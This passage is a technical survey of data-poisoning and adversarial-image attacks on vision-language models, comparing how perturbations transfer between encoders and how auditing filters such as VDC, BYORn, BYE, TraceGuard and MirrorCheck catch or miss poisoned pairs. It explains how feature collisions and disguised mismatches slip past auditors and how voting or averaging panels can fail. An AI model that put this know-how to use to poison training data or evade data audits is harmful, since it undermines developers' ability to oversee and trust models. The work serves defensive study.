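The patches that matter to LLaVA-1.5 overlapped no more than expected by chance with those that matter to CLIP ViT-L, the type of encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. They overlapped more, but still not much, with the regions that CLIP associates with a caption of the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that such differences make attacks transfer less well, since an attack may concentrate on patches that the victim hardly uses.

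Differences in attention maps evidently don't prevent one image from misleading both models, because images made to mislead CLIP ruined LLaVA-1.5's captions in experiments by Mei and colleagues. One reason may be that each patch's features also contain information from other patches, so an alteration can affect the language model without covering the regions it weighs most. Different attention maps are therefore poor evidence that an auditor will fail independently of the model it protects. Similar features on clean photographs are also poor evidence that the two will fail together.

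### From one encoder family to another

Mei and colleagues also tested models with more distant encoders, allowing changes of up to 16/255. The next table shows the percentage drop in caption scores from their clean values. The CLIP, TeCoA and FARE figures for LLaVA-1.5 come from the experiment with the smaller limit of 8/255. A dash means the team didn't report that combination.

| Encoder for which they altered the images | LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
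|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 97% | 43% | 6% | 5% |
| TeCoA | 81% | 89% | 27% | 26% |
| FARE | 66% | 91% | 33% | 27% |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 1% | – | 93% | 5% |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | −3% | – | 3% | 86% |

Images made for the encoder of mPLUG-Owl2 or Qwen-VL badly degraded that model's performance but had almost no effect on the other models. The negative figure most likely arose because the clean and altered scores came from different image samples. Qwen-VL's encoder is a CLIP-type encoder, so a shared type of training objective was not enough for strong transfer.

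The team suggests that these encoders develop specialised features during training within a large vision-language model. To support this, they plotted features from three encoders, which formed separate clusters. This is weak evidence, because a second encoder could store the same information in a different arrangement. Its features would then form a separate cluster, yet every alteration would still transfer perfectly. The measured scores are much stronger evidence.

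A perturbation made with many encoders can reach much further. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made universal perturbations with pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP-type encoders and tested them on nine others. The test encoders included five from OpenAI, along with SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and two more CLIP variants. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 12/255. The researchers measured success as the relative loss of performance:

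$$\text{loss} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

If accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent, for example, the loss is 75 percent. The classification column in the next table averages results over eight image sets and all nine test encoders. The caption columns use COCO photographs.

| Encoders in the pool | Loss in classification | Loss in LLaVA's captions | Loss in BLIP-2's captions |
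|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

The classification average combines very different losses on different image sets. With 64 encoders, the loss was 97.8 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, and 63.4 percent on ImageNet. The effect of architecture again depended on direction. Perturbations made with convolutional encoders worked poorly on vision transformers, while those made with transformers also worked on convolutional encoders.

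Huang and colleagues also made targeted perturbations, which move any image towards a text the attacker chooses, and they show examples of vision-language models describing the altered image to match that text. These perturbations are closer to what a disguised mismatch requires. An attacker who doesn't know the auditor's encoder might use many public encoders to make a photograph of O pass as D. But the attack could fail if the perturbation also works on the target's encoder.

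These experiments used different source encoders and target models from those that found poor transfer from mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, which may explain the apparent conflict. Mei and colleagues used one encoder at a time, including two that developers had adapted to particular models. Huang and colleagues used pools of many general-purpose encoders and tested their perturbation on other CLIP-type encoders or models built on them. With only one encoder in the pool, the perturbation reduced LLaVA's caption score by just 9.4 percent, not far from the 5 and 6 percent reductions that images made for CLIP caused in Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. The larger pools produced the strongest effects, even though Huang and colleagues limited the perturbation to 12/255, compared with 16/255 in the tests across families.

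The results from Kim and colleagues are also compatible, because each encoder can have severe weaknesses that others don't share. An auditor with an encoder unlike the target's therefore has a fair chance of correctly reading an image made to mislead only the target's encoder. It is less protected against images designed to mislead many encoders.

### Poisoned pairs made with a different encoder

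Xu and colleagues tested transfer by training LLaVA-1.5 on poison images, which were feature collisions made with the encoders of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 under the same limit of 8/255. Two of the four tasks were the politicians and warning lights from their labelling tests. In the other two, the poison presented junk food as healthy and children's video games as good for physical health. The poison was weaker than poison made with LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, but it was generally still effective, with one exception.

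InstructBLIP uses EVA-CLIP, so the alterations must have partly carried over from EVA-CLIP to OpenAI's CLIP. This transfer is more relevant to auditing than damage to captions, because LLaVA-1.5 could learn what the attacker wanted only if the features moved towards O.

A poison image that transfers to the target may also transfer to the auditor. If the auditor happens to use the encoder the attacker used to make the poison, the collision affects it at full strength, and it has the best chance of finding a contradiction, even though the target has a different encoder. If the auditor's encoder is unrelated to both the attacker's and the target's, the image may just look like D to the auditor.

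Like a loose collision, partial transfer can be strong enough to harm the target but too weak to push the auditor's score below the pass mark. This can happen even if both encoders respond to the image identically.

### Will encoders become more alike?

Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on a common representation of the world, which they call the platonic representation. They reason that images and texts are products of the same reality, and that a network has fewer ways to represent that reality if it must perform many tasks well. Larger networks are also more likely to find a common representation. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike in which images they placed close together. Similarity between vision and language models was higher for more capable models, but reached only about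 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong agreement with some noise or a real difference.

Later work both extends and narrows the claim. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text features from one model into those of another without any texts that both models had encoded. This would be difficult unless the two sets of features had much the same structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common similarity measures rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still agreed on which items are close neighbours.

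Agreement on neighbours would help auditors from different families judge ordinary pairs correctly, but might also make them confuse the same scenes. It is much weaker evidence about how encoders respond to altered images, because neighbour scores come from clean ones. X-Transfer perturbations become more successful as the pool of encoders grows, which fits the idea that encoders have common weaknesses. But all the encoders in those pools were of the CLIP type, so this result is little evidence about encoders in general. If future encoders also converged in their response to altered images, changing the auditor's encoder would matter less. Auditors would find collisions more easily and disguised mismatches less easily, much as if they shared the target's encoder.

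### Auditors with undisclosed encoders

A builder who buys access to a commercial model usually can't find out which encoder it contains. A model from a different company may still use an encoder related to CLIP, and images made to mislead CLIP may mislead even an unrelated encoder.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs, using a second model to judge whether the captions had become wrong. When they altered the photographs for CLIP ViT-L/14 alone, their own method succeeded on 55.4 percent of images for LLaVA, 39.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2 percent for InternVL3. For the commercial models, they altered the photographs using three CLIP encoders and added a technique that improves transfer.

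| Commercial model | Success, earlier method (VT-Attack) | Success, new method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 81.7% |

These rates probably overstate the effect of the alterations. In the same study, one weak attack was counted as successful on 17.6 percent of images for LLaVA, even though captions matched the images as well on average as they did without an attack. The judge may have counted some ordinary variation as success. The new method also applies its limit of 8/255 as an average across the image, so it can change important regions by more than that. Even so, the rates for the commercial models are far above this apparent background rate. Keeping an encoder secret doesn't make a model immune to images made for CLIP, but the results don't show whether any of these products contains a CLIP encoder.

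A buyer can test whether a collision transfers to the auditor without knowing the encoder. The test needs photographs of D altered to collide with O in the target's encoder, the clean originals, and copies of the originals with random noise as large as the alteration. The auditor should first describe each image without its text. If it describes the altered images as O but the noisy copies as D, the collision transfers and the auditor has the evidence to reject the pair. If it describes nearly all the altered images as D, it sees them accurately and will probably keep the poison. If it describes them as something else, this suggests that the alteration disturbs the auditor without making it mistake D for O.

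The buyer should then submit the same images with their texts, because an auditor can describe an image correctly and still rely on the text. A set of disguised mismatches would test the opposite case, where an accurate description exposes the poison. The buyer could broaden the test with the ready-made perturbations that Huang and colleagues have published. Having the auditor describe each clean photograph several times would show how much its answers vary without any perturbation. Kim and colleagues found that a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL's repeated captions differed enough to count as changed.

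Such a test applies only to the model version and the kinds of alteration that the buyer tested. The provider may replace the encoder or change how it resizes images, so the buyer would have to repeat the test after an update. Even if the auditor wrongly accepts none of 200 disguised mismatches, the true rate for images made in the same way could be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An attacker can also buy access to the same auditor and keep trying images until it accepts some.

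## Filters tested on poisoned data, and what changed when their encoder was replaced

Builders who don't want to make their own poisoned data can start from filters that researchers have already tested on such data. Three of these filters differ in how much they share with the target model. VDC queries a separate vision-language model about each image, BYORn uses the target before fine-tuning, and BYE uses the target after it has trained on the poisoned data. A fourth filter, TraceGuard, compares pairs across the whole dataset and has also been tested with four other encoders.

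### VDC questions a separate model

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, observed that wrongly labelled images and many backdoored images have the same defect, a label that doesn't match what the image shows. VDC looks for this mismatch by asking questions. For each label, ChatGPT writes questions that a correctly labelled image should answer with "yes". For "airplane", one question is whether the object in the image is designed for flying. A vision-language model answers from the image. It also responds to general requests, such as one for a brief description, and ChatGPT compares those responses with the label. The score is the share of the $N_q$ answers that fit the label:

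$$s = \frac{\text{answers that fit the label}}{N_q}$$

VDC removes an image if its score $s$ is below a threshold. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a horse and relabels it "airplane". If one answer in six fits an airplane, $s$ is 0.17, and VDC removes the image at a threshold of 0.5. The trigger doesn't help the attacker here, because the model still describes a horse.

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC against six kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its recall was above 99.8 percent for every trigger on both datasets, with false-positive rates of 2.75 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.55 percent on the ImageNet subset. A rival method, CT, which trains on the suspect data and needs a small clean set, removed fewer than 0.5 percent of clean images on average, but it missed every image with a warping trigger in the ImageNet subset.

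In all six attacks, however, the attacker had changed the label, so a person could notice that each poisoned image didn't match its label. The attackers had also not fitted the triggers to a vision-language model's encoder, so the choice of encoder probably mattered little.

The choice of encoder should matter much more for a feature collision. VDC works with any vision-language model, including one built on the target's encoder. With that encoder, the model's answers should expose the altered pair, but VDC has nothing to detect if the alteration doesn't affect the model's encoder. With either encoder, VDC can't detect a trigger in an accurately captioned image.

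### BYORn and BYE use the target itself

*BYORn* (Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained model that is about to be fine-tuned to check whether each training response is plausible for its image and prompt. During training, it replaces implausible responses with ones the model generates, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's response. The auditor and the target start with the same encoder, connector and language model, so they have no initial difference in resolution or weights.

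Sabolić and colleagues report that BYORn consistently made models more robust to backdoors while preserving their performance on clean tasks. They also report that it balances the two better than earlier defences and still works against attacks designed to circumvent it.

BYORn starts with the target's own encoder, so it should detect a close feature collision. Running it on Shadowcast pairs would test this directly. The prediction fails for concepts that the pretrained model already confuses, such as two similar dashboard lights. BYORn also can't detect poisoning if the response is correct and only the image contains a trigger, or if a backdoored encoder makes a false response look right.

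Using the target as its own auditor may also lead BYORn to replace correct responses with worse ones. Builders often fine-tune a model on material its pretraining didn't cover, such as how a specialist reads an X-ray, and the pretrained model may then rate a correct response as implausible. BYORn preserved clean-task performance, which suggests that this did little harm on the tasks the team tested.

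BYE needs a target that has already learned from the poison. As Rong (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning Without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-Tuning*, explains, it extracts attention maps from the fine-tuned model and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread. If $a_j$ is the share of attention on visual token $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

Attention spread evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens has an entropy of $\ln 576 = 6.36$. If the model has learned to respond to a small patch and divides its attention equally among four tokens there, the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. BYE finds the layers in which the training examples split into two groups by entropy, clusters the examples, and removes the suspicious cluster.

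Rong reports that BYE reduces attack success to near zero across several datasets, models and trigger types, while maintaining clean-task performance and using no clean reference data. BYE needs the target's own weights because the attention patterns it looks for arise only after the poison has changed the model. A separate auditor with a copy of the encoder would not show those patterns. The builder therefore has to fine-tune twice, once to expose the poison and again without it.

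Some poisoned images may leave the model's attention unchanged. Shadowcast alters the whole image and uses no trigger, so the model may distribute its attention much as it does for a clean photograph. The same could happen if the trigger is an ordinary object that would attract attention anyway.

### Why TraceGuard compares pairs with one another

VDC and BYORn are per-pair checks. TraceGuard is a corpus-level check, and Li and colleagues justify it by considering what any successful attack has to achieve. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it raises some measure of the attacker's goal by at least $\kappa$. Let $\epsilon$ be the poisoned share of the dataset, $|\mathcal{Z}|$ the number of patterns that poisoned pairs have in common, and $R$ the part of the change that comes from anything else. At least one pattern $z$ must then make a contribution $I(z)$ of a certain size:

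$$\max_z I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|}$$

If the attacker halves the number of poisoned pairs in a large dataset, each remaining pair must contribute roughly twice as much for the attack to work. Making the pattern rarer, or its effects on training less consistent, should therefore weaken the attack, but making each pair look plausible does not necessarily weaken it.

The inequality assumes that $R$ is too small to make the attack succeed on its own. It also does not determine whether a public encoder's features will reveal the pattern, which Li and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

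TraceGuard calculates six features for each image-text pair without training the target model. By default, it uses the image and text encoders of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. Two features measure whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, and the reverse. A third measures how much a pair's similarity to the same neighbours drops from images to texts. Two others measure how common the pair's most frequent phrase is in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase would make the text more like those of pairs with similar images.

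The sixth feature, neighbour disagreement, measures whether the order of two steps matters. One step goes from a pair to those with the most similar images, and the other to those with the most similar texts. With $P_x$ and $P_y$ as the matrices of image and text steps, the value for pair $i$ is

$$D(i) = \left\| (P_xP_y)_i - (P_yP_x)_i \right\|$$

Suppose a dataset has five image-text pairs, and each step goes to the single nearest neighbour. Pair 1 has an image with the features of a burger and a text about salad.

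| Pair | Nearest image | Nearest text | Image step, then text step | Text step, then image step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, burger features with salad text | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, burger | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, burger | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, salad | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, salad | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The two routes from pair 1 end at different pairs. The difference between the rows is (0, 0, 1, 0, −1), so $D(1) = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. For each of the other four pairs, both routes end at the same pair, so $D$ is 0. TraceGuard uses ten weighted neighbours, which gives values between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$.

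Pair 1 resembles a Shadowcast pair as the target's own encoder represents it. An encoder unaffected by the alteration would place the image among the salads, and the disagreement would disappear. Yet with ViT-B/32, neighbour disagreement alone identified 90 percent of Shadowcast pairs at a 5 percent false-positive rate. CLIP similarity identified 2 percent at the same rate.

The disagreement also increased as the team strengthened the attack without adding poisoned pairs. Part of the alteration may therefore have transferred to ViT-B/32. This would have changed which images were near each other but lowered the image-text similarity too little to expose most of the poisoned pairs. Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and similarities among the poisoned texts could also have contributed.

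### How TraceGuard decides what to remove

A clean pair can have an extreme value for a harmless reason, so TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings and counts how many place each pair in the top 10 percent. It generally chooses the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts. It then cuts that ranking at the fraction $p$ that maximizes $p(c - 2)$, where $c$ is the average count above the cut minus the average below it. $c$ must be at least 1.

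For example, suppose $c$ is 3.6 for the top 2 percent, 3.1 for the top 5 percent and 2.4 for the top 10 percent. The values of $p(c - 2)$ are 0.032, 0.055 and 0.040, so TraceGuard selects the top 5 percent. If no cut qualifies, it selects the top 1 percent.

TraceGuard then tries to improve this first selection. It looks for uncommon phrases that many of the suspects share, and can replace the selection with all pairs that contain them. If it finds none, it looks for a sharp drop in one of the features and can keep only the pairs above the drop. On MP-Nav, an attack that, like Shadowcast, links one concept to another, this second stage raised recall from 5 to 100 percent and lowered the false-positive rate from 20.1 to 4.4 percent.

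### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested the filters on 19 attack configurations. Eight targeted image-text training or retrieval, nine targeted the fine-tuning of vision-language models, and two came from attacks on image encoders. The isolation filter in the table is the method Huang, Erfani and colleagues used to find the repeated birthday cake.

| Filter | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate | Shadowcast recall | Shadowcast false-positive rate |
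|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 36.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 5.2% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 14% | 23.4% |
| Isolation filter | 7.4% | 3.8% | 50% | 5.0% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 100% | 7.4% |

VDC removed a smaller share of Shadowcast's poisoned pairs than of the clean ones. This may be because the alterations didn't affect VDC's encoder, but the team did not run VDC with different encoders, so the result can't confirm it. VDC still caught 98.4 percent of the pairs in a simple patch backdoor, where the captions don't match the images.

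TraceGuard also did well on two attacks that VDC mostly missed. On Concept-Guided Backdoor, where the poisoned texts repeat the attacker's phrase, its recall was 100 percent and it removed no clean pairs. On CBV, the clean-label attack, its recall was 90 percent. The comparison may somewhat favor TraceGuard, because its developers ran all the tests and because VDC was designed for class labels, while many of these attacks use captions or longer responses.

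Training on the filtered data reduced the attack measure to 1 percent or less in 13 of the 19 configurations. The choice of pairs mattered more than the number removed. For BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP-type models, filtering with TraceGuard reduced attack success from 88.7 to 4.2 percent, but removing the same number of pairs at random left it at 88.8 percent.

High recall did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91 percent of the poisoned pairs from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons the training texts, yet attack success rose from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. In a separate run, removing only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had found still left attack success at 79.0 percent. Removing all the poisoned pairs lowered it to 1.6 percent, so the few that TraceGuard missed were sustaining the attack.

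On Shadowcast, filtering reduced attack success from 97.2 to 0.2 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on the clean task from 90.2 to 72.0 percent. The wrongly removed clean pairs don't explain this loss, because accuracy was only 69.5 percent when the team removed all the poisoned pairs and kept every clean one. One possible reason is that the poisoned pairs also contain accurate texts about D, which may have helped the model on the clean task.

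### Replacing TraceGuard's encoder

Li and colleagues tested how much these results depend on the encoder by replacing ViT-B/32 with four others and rerunning TraceGuard on the same 19 datasets. They kept the other settings fixed and recalculated every feature. MP-Nav and C² Attack, another backdoor, show how much the results could vary between attacks. The last two columns give averages over all 19 datasets.

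| Encoder | Shadowcast recall | Shadowcast false-positive rate | MP-Nav recall | BadCLIP++ recall | C² Attack recall | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% | 5.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67.4% | 5.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.3% | 0% | 1% | 99.6% | 72.4% | 6.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 61.7% | 20% | 63.3% | 12.7% |
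| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.4% | 0% | 10.3% | 0% | 28.1% | 9.1% |

OpenCLIP's recall on Shadowcast was about as good as the default's, but it removed half of the clean pairs. SigLIP matched the default on both Shadowcast measures but missed every MP-Nav pair. On BadCLIP++, it removed 10.3 percent of the poisoned pairs and 10.0 percent of the clean ones, hardly better than random selection.

The encoder's family poorly predicted how well the filter would detect any single attack. CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 come from the same developer and differ mainly in image patch size, yet one gave 100 percent recall on Shadowcast and the other 3 percent. RN50, a convolutional network from the same developer, matched the default encoder on BadCLIP++ but was useless on C² Attack, while ViT-B/16 matched the default only on C² Attack and was useless on BadCLIP++.

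Replacement encoders from the same family as the default tended to give recall closer to the default's. Recall was within two percentage points of the default's on 12 of the 19 attacks with ViT-B/16, 11 with RN50, 9 with OpenCLIP and 4 with SigLIP. This tendency would be little help to a builder whose data contained one of the attacks on which a same-family encoder differed by more.

With every encoder, TraceGuard had 100 percent recall on three attacks, CorruptEncoder, TrojVLM and VL-Trojan, and it removed no clean pairs for the first two. Repeated wording may explain this. If all the poisoned texts share an uncommon phrase, TraceGuard can select every pair that contains it, even when the encoder changes.

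These results show that the encoder can determine whether a filter finds the poison, but they don't separate the encoder's effect from that of TraceGuard's rules. A small change in the features could make TraceGuard select a different ranking or phrase, which could raise recall from almost nothing to 100 percent. The fixed settings may also suit ViT-B/32 best, since Li and colleagues presumably developed the method with it. Measuring neighbour disagreement separately with each encoder would avoid some of these problems.

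The test also doesn't compare auditors that share the target's encoder with auditors that don't. None of the five encoders is the CLIP ViT-L encoder in LLaVA-1.5. TraceGuard also compares features across a dataset, whereas a vision-language auditor uses a language model to judge each pair. A more direct experiment would be to make Shadowcast pairs for LLaVA-1.5's encoder, then run the same filter with that encoder and with several others. If a shared encoder helps expose collisions, neighbour disagreement should separate poisoned from clean pairs best when the encoders match.

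### Clean data and other limits

TraceGuard also discards pairs from clean data. In tests, it removed 5 to 10 percent of each single-source dataset and 20 percent of a mixture of four. The mixture had equal numbers of pairs from CC3M, the COCO training and validation sets, and CIRR, an image-retrieval dataset. FineVision combines more than 200 sources, so the mixture is the closer comparison. At the same 20 percent rate, TraceGuard would discard 4.8 million FineVision samples.

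The losses fell unevenly on the four sources. TraceGuard removed 5 percent of CC3M's pairs when it filtered them alone but 41.4 percent when they were part of the mixture. It removed only 5.7 percent of the pairs from the COCO validation set in the same mixture. Whether a corpus-level check flags a harmless pair can therefore change when the builder adds another source. VDC's false-positive rate, by contrast, was identical for all six triggers, because whether it flags a clean image doesn't depend on the other images in the dataset.

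The amount of poison and the mix of attacks also affected the results. On Concept-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard caught all the poisoned pairs when they made up 10 percent of the data but only 3.4 percent of them when they made up 20 percent. When one dataset combined BadCLIP++ with a patch backdoor, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ pairs and 4.7 percent of the patch pairs. When two more attacks were added, it caught nearly all the patch pairs and almost none of the BadCLIP++ pairs. Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can also sometimes evade it, though several of the evasions weakened the attack itself.

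Comparing pairs takes considerable but not prohibitive computing time. The two main stages took three to four hours in total on the largest dataset, which had about 590,000 pairs. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a dataset the size of FineVision would take five to seven days on the same hardware.

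## Using several auditors with different encoders

A filter can find a poison with one encoder and miss it with another, so a builder might run several auditors with different encoders and combine their verdicts. The benefit depends on how the builder combines them. The builder can drop an image-text pair if any auditor flags it, drop it if most flag it, average the auditors' scores, or drop it when the auditors disagree about what the image shows.

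### Votes and averages

Suppose a panel has five auditors. One uses the target's encoder, F, and the other four use encoders that the attacker's alterations don't affect. Each auditor rejects 5 percent of clean pairs and 80 percent of pairs whose image and text conflict in the features it receives. In a feature collision, only the auditor with F receives that conflict. The other four receive what looks like a clean pair, so each rejects it 5 percent of the time. In a disguised mismatch, the other four receive the conflict and the auditor with F receives what looks like a clean pair. An accurately captioned image with a trigger produces no conflict for any of the five.

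If the auditors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five rejects a clean pair is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 = 0.226$$

The same kind of calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Rule | Clean pairs removed | Feature collisions removed | Disguised mismatches removed | True matches with a trigger removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with F alone | 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
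| Any of the five objects | 22.6% | 83.7% | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| At least three object | 0.1% | 1.1% | 82.7% | 0.1% |

The any-objection rule removes 22,600 of every 100,000 clean pairs but catches only 3.7 percentage points more of the collisions than the auditor with F does alone. That gain is accidental, because the four other auditors reject collisions no more often than clean pairs. The rule is much more useful against disguised mismatches, since any one of four auditors can catch them.

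The majority rule removes almost no clean pairs, but it also misses nearly all collisions, because the four auditors that don't flag a collision outvote the one that does. Starting with the auditor that shares the target's encoder, then adding four others and taking a majority vote, would reduce recall on collisions from 80 percent to about 1 percent.

Neither rule helps with true matches, which they remove at the same rate as clean pairs.

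To limit the any-objection rule's total losses to 5 percent, the builder would have to make each auditor lenient enough to reject only about 1 percent of clean pairs, which would lower its recall. Real losses also depend on how much the auditors' false alarms overlap, just as the number of poisoned pairs that get through depends on the correlation between their misses. Suppose a tenth of clean pairs are confusing, and each auditor rejects 41 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest, which is still 5 percent overall. The any-objection rule then removes 13.7 percent of clean pairs, compared with 22.6 percent if false alarms were independent. The majority rule removes 3.3 percent, nearly 30 times as many as it would with independent false alarms.

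Averaging has much the same weakness as voting. In the earlier example of a collision, the auditor with F gave the pair a score of 0.31 and the auditor with G gave it 0.995. Their average is 0.65, well above the pass mark of 0.5. If a third auditor also gave the pair 0.995, it would pass even if the auditor with F gave it zero, because the average would be 0.66. TraceGuard generally selects one of its rankings instead of averaging them, so the weaker rankings can't dilute a strong one.

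For the disguised mismatch, the scores were 0.95 with F and 0.10 with G. Their average is 0.53, which is high enough to keep the pair. Adding three more auditors like G lowers the average to 0.27, and the pair is rejected. The builder could give some auditors more weight, but the best weights for catching collisions are the worst for catching disguised mismatches.

All three rules also multiply the computing cost. Five auditors would have to make 120 million judgements to cover FineVision's 24 million samples.

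### Comparing descriptions

The fourth rule treats disagreement itself as the warning sign, so one auditor with the evidence can't lose a vote. A builder could apply it as follows:

1. Choose one auditor with the target's encoder and one with an encoder from a different family.
2. Give each auditor the image without its text, and ask both to describe what it shows.
3. Compare the two descriptions, either with a text-only language model or with a text encoder.
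4. Flag the image if the descriptions differ by more than a limit set on clean images.

With a text encoder $T$, and with $a_F$ and $a_G$ as the two descriptions of image $x$, the difference is

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(T(a_F(x)),\, T(a_G(x))\big)$$

Suppose a photograph of a salad collides with burgers in F. The first auditor describes a burger and the second a salad, so $d$ is large and the disagreement rule flags the image without having to establish which auditor is right. If the panel had three more auditors with encoders like G, it would vote four to one to keep the pair.

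If the alteration transfers to G, both auditors describe a burger and the disagreement disappears. But both descriptions contradict the text about salad, so an ordinary check of image against text should catch the pair. That check is also necessary for crude poison, where an attacker pairs an unaltered photograph of a burger with a text about salad. Both auditors correctly describe a burger, so the disagreement rule doesn't flag the pair.

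Comparing each description with the text afterwards helps to identify the kind of poison.

| Description from the auditor with F | Description from the auditor with G | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the text | Fits the text | Feature collision, or an ordinary error by the first auditor |
| Fits the text | Contradicts the text | Disguised mismatch, or an ordinary error by the second auditor |
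| Contradicts the text | Contradicts the text | Wrong or crudely poisoned text, or a collision that transfers |
| Fits the text | Fits the text | Clean pair, or a true match with a trigger |

Given the first row, the second auditor may not be worth adding. If the text is plainly descriptive, the first auditor's description is enough to expose a collision.

The second auditor is more useful when a description is hard to compare with the text. A training example might pair the question "Would this suit someone on a diet?" with the answer "Yes, it is a sensible choice". The description "burger" doesn't flatly contradict that answer, but if one auditor reports "burger" and the other reports "salad", the two descriptions clearly conflict. The second auditor can also expose disguised mismatches, which matters if the target's encoder will differ from F or will change in training.

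### Ordinary disagreement

Two auditors will often describe a clean photograph differently. One may mention a dog on a sofa and the other a bright living room, and both may be right. Even a single model's captions for the same image can differ, and Kim and colleagues found this in a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL's repeated captions. Two models with different encoders and language models would probably differ at least as often under the same criterion. At that rate, the rule would flag about 4.2 million of FineVision's 17 million images.

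Most of the flagged pairs would be clean. In a dataset with 50 poisoned pairs and 3,500 clean ones, a rule that flags 90 percent of the poisoned pairs and 25 percent of the clean ones would flag 45 poisoned pairs and 875 clean ones. A person could review those 920 pairs in a day or two, but not the 4.2 million that the rule could flag in a much larger dataset.

Some of this variation is random, and the builder can estimate it by having each auditor describe the image twice. With $a_F'$ and $a_G'$ as the second descriptions, and $d(a,b)$ as the difference between any two descriptions, the excess disagreement is

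$$\Delta(x) = d(a_F, a_G) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[d(a_F, a_F') + d(a_G, a_G')\big]$$

When the two auditors' descriptions of an image differ by 0.5, and two descriptions from the same auditor differ by 0.4, the excess is only 0.1. If each auditor nearly repeats itself instead, the excess is close to 0.5, and the image is more suspicious. Having each auditor describe the image twice doubles the number of descriptions.

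Subtracting random variation doesn't remove consistent differences between encoders. An auditor built on CLIP may give the same wrong answer every time about which way a dog is facing. Telling both auditors to name only the main objects would avoid many of the false alarms this causes, but it would also hide any poison that concerns a smaller detail, such as which warning light is on.

### Tests that come close

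*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) used a simple version of the disagreement rule as a baseline for detecting altered images. The baseline queried five vision-language models and flagged an image if their answers diverged. Its accuracy was between 57 and 70 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent on equal numbers of clean and altered images. The test used images submitted to a finished model, so it doesn't measure how the rule would perform on poisoned instruction data. But it gives little reason to expect the rule to work well without refinement.

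MirrorCheck replaces the second description with a second image. The model under attack captions the original image, and a text-to-image generator draws a new picture from that caption. An encoder then compares the new picture with the original, and the method flags the original if their cosine similarity is too low. If a picture of a salad has been altered to have the features of a burger, the caption mentions a burger and the generator draws one. An encoder that the alteration doesn't affect then gives the two pictures a low similarity.

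The researchers tested five CLIP encoders for the comparison. The table shows one test, an attack on UniDiffuser, a model that can both caption and generate images. The attacker altered each photograph so that its features would resemble those of an image of something else.

| Encoder for the comparison | Mean similarity, clean images | Mean similarity, altered images | Altered images caught | Clean images flagged |
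|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 0.720 | 0.414 | 91.7% | 8.5% |
| RN101 | 0.818 | 0.628 | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.758 | 0.515 | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 36.8% | 63.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.723 | 0.516 | 87.4% | 12.7% |
| Average of all five | – | – | 87.0% | 13.0% |

ViT-B/32 did worse than guessing because the attacker had tailored the alterations to it. It gave the altered photograph the features of the wrong object, and the generator drew that same object from the wrong caption, so the features of the two images matched. This is a measured common-mode failure, since the caption and the check were wrong for the same reason. The other four encoders detected most of the alterations, even though they also came from OpenAI's CLIP family.

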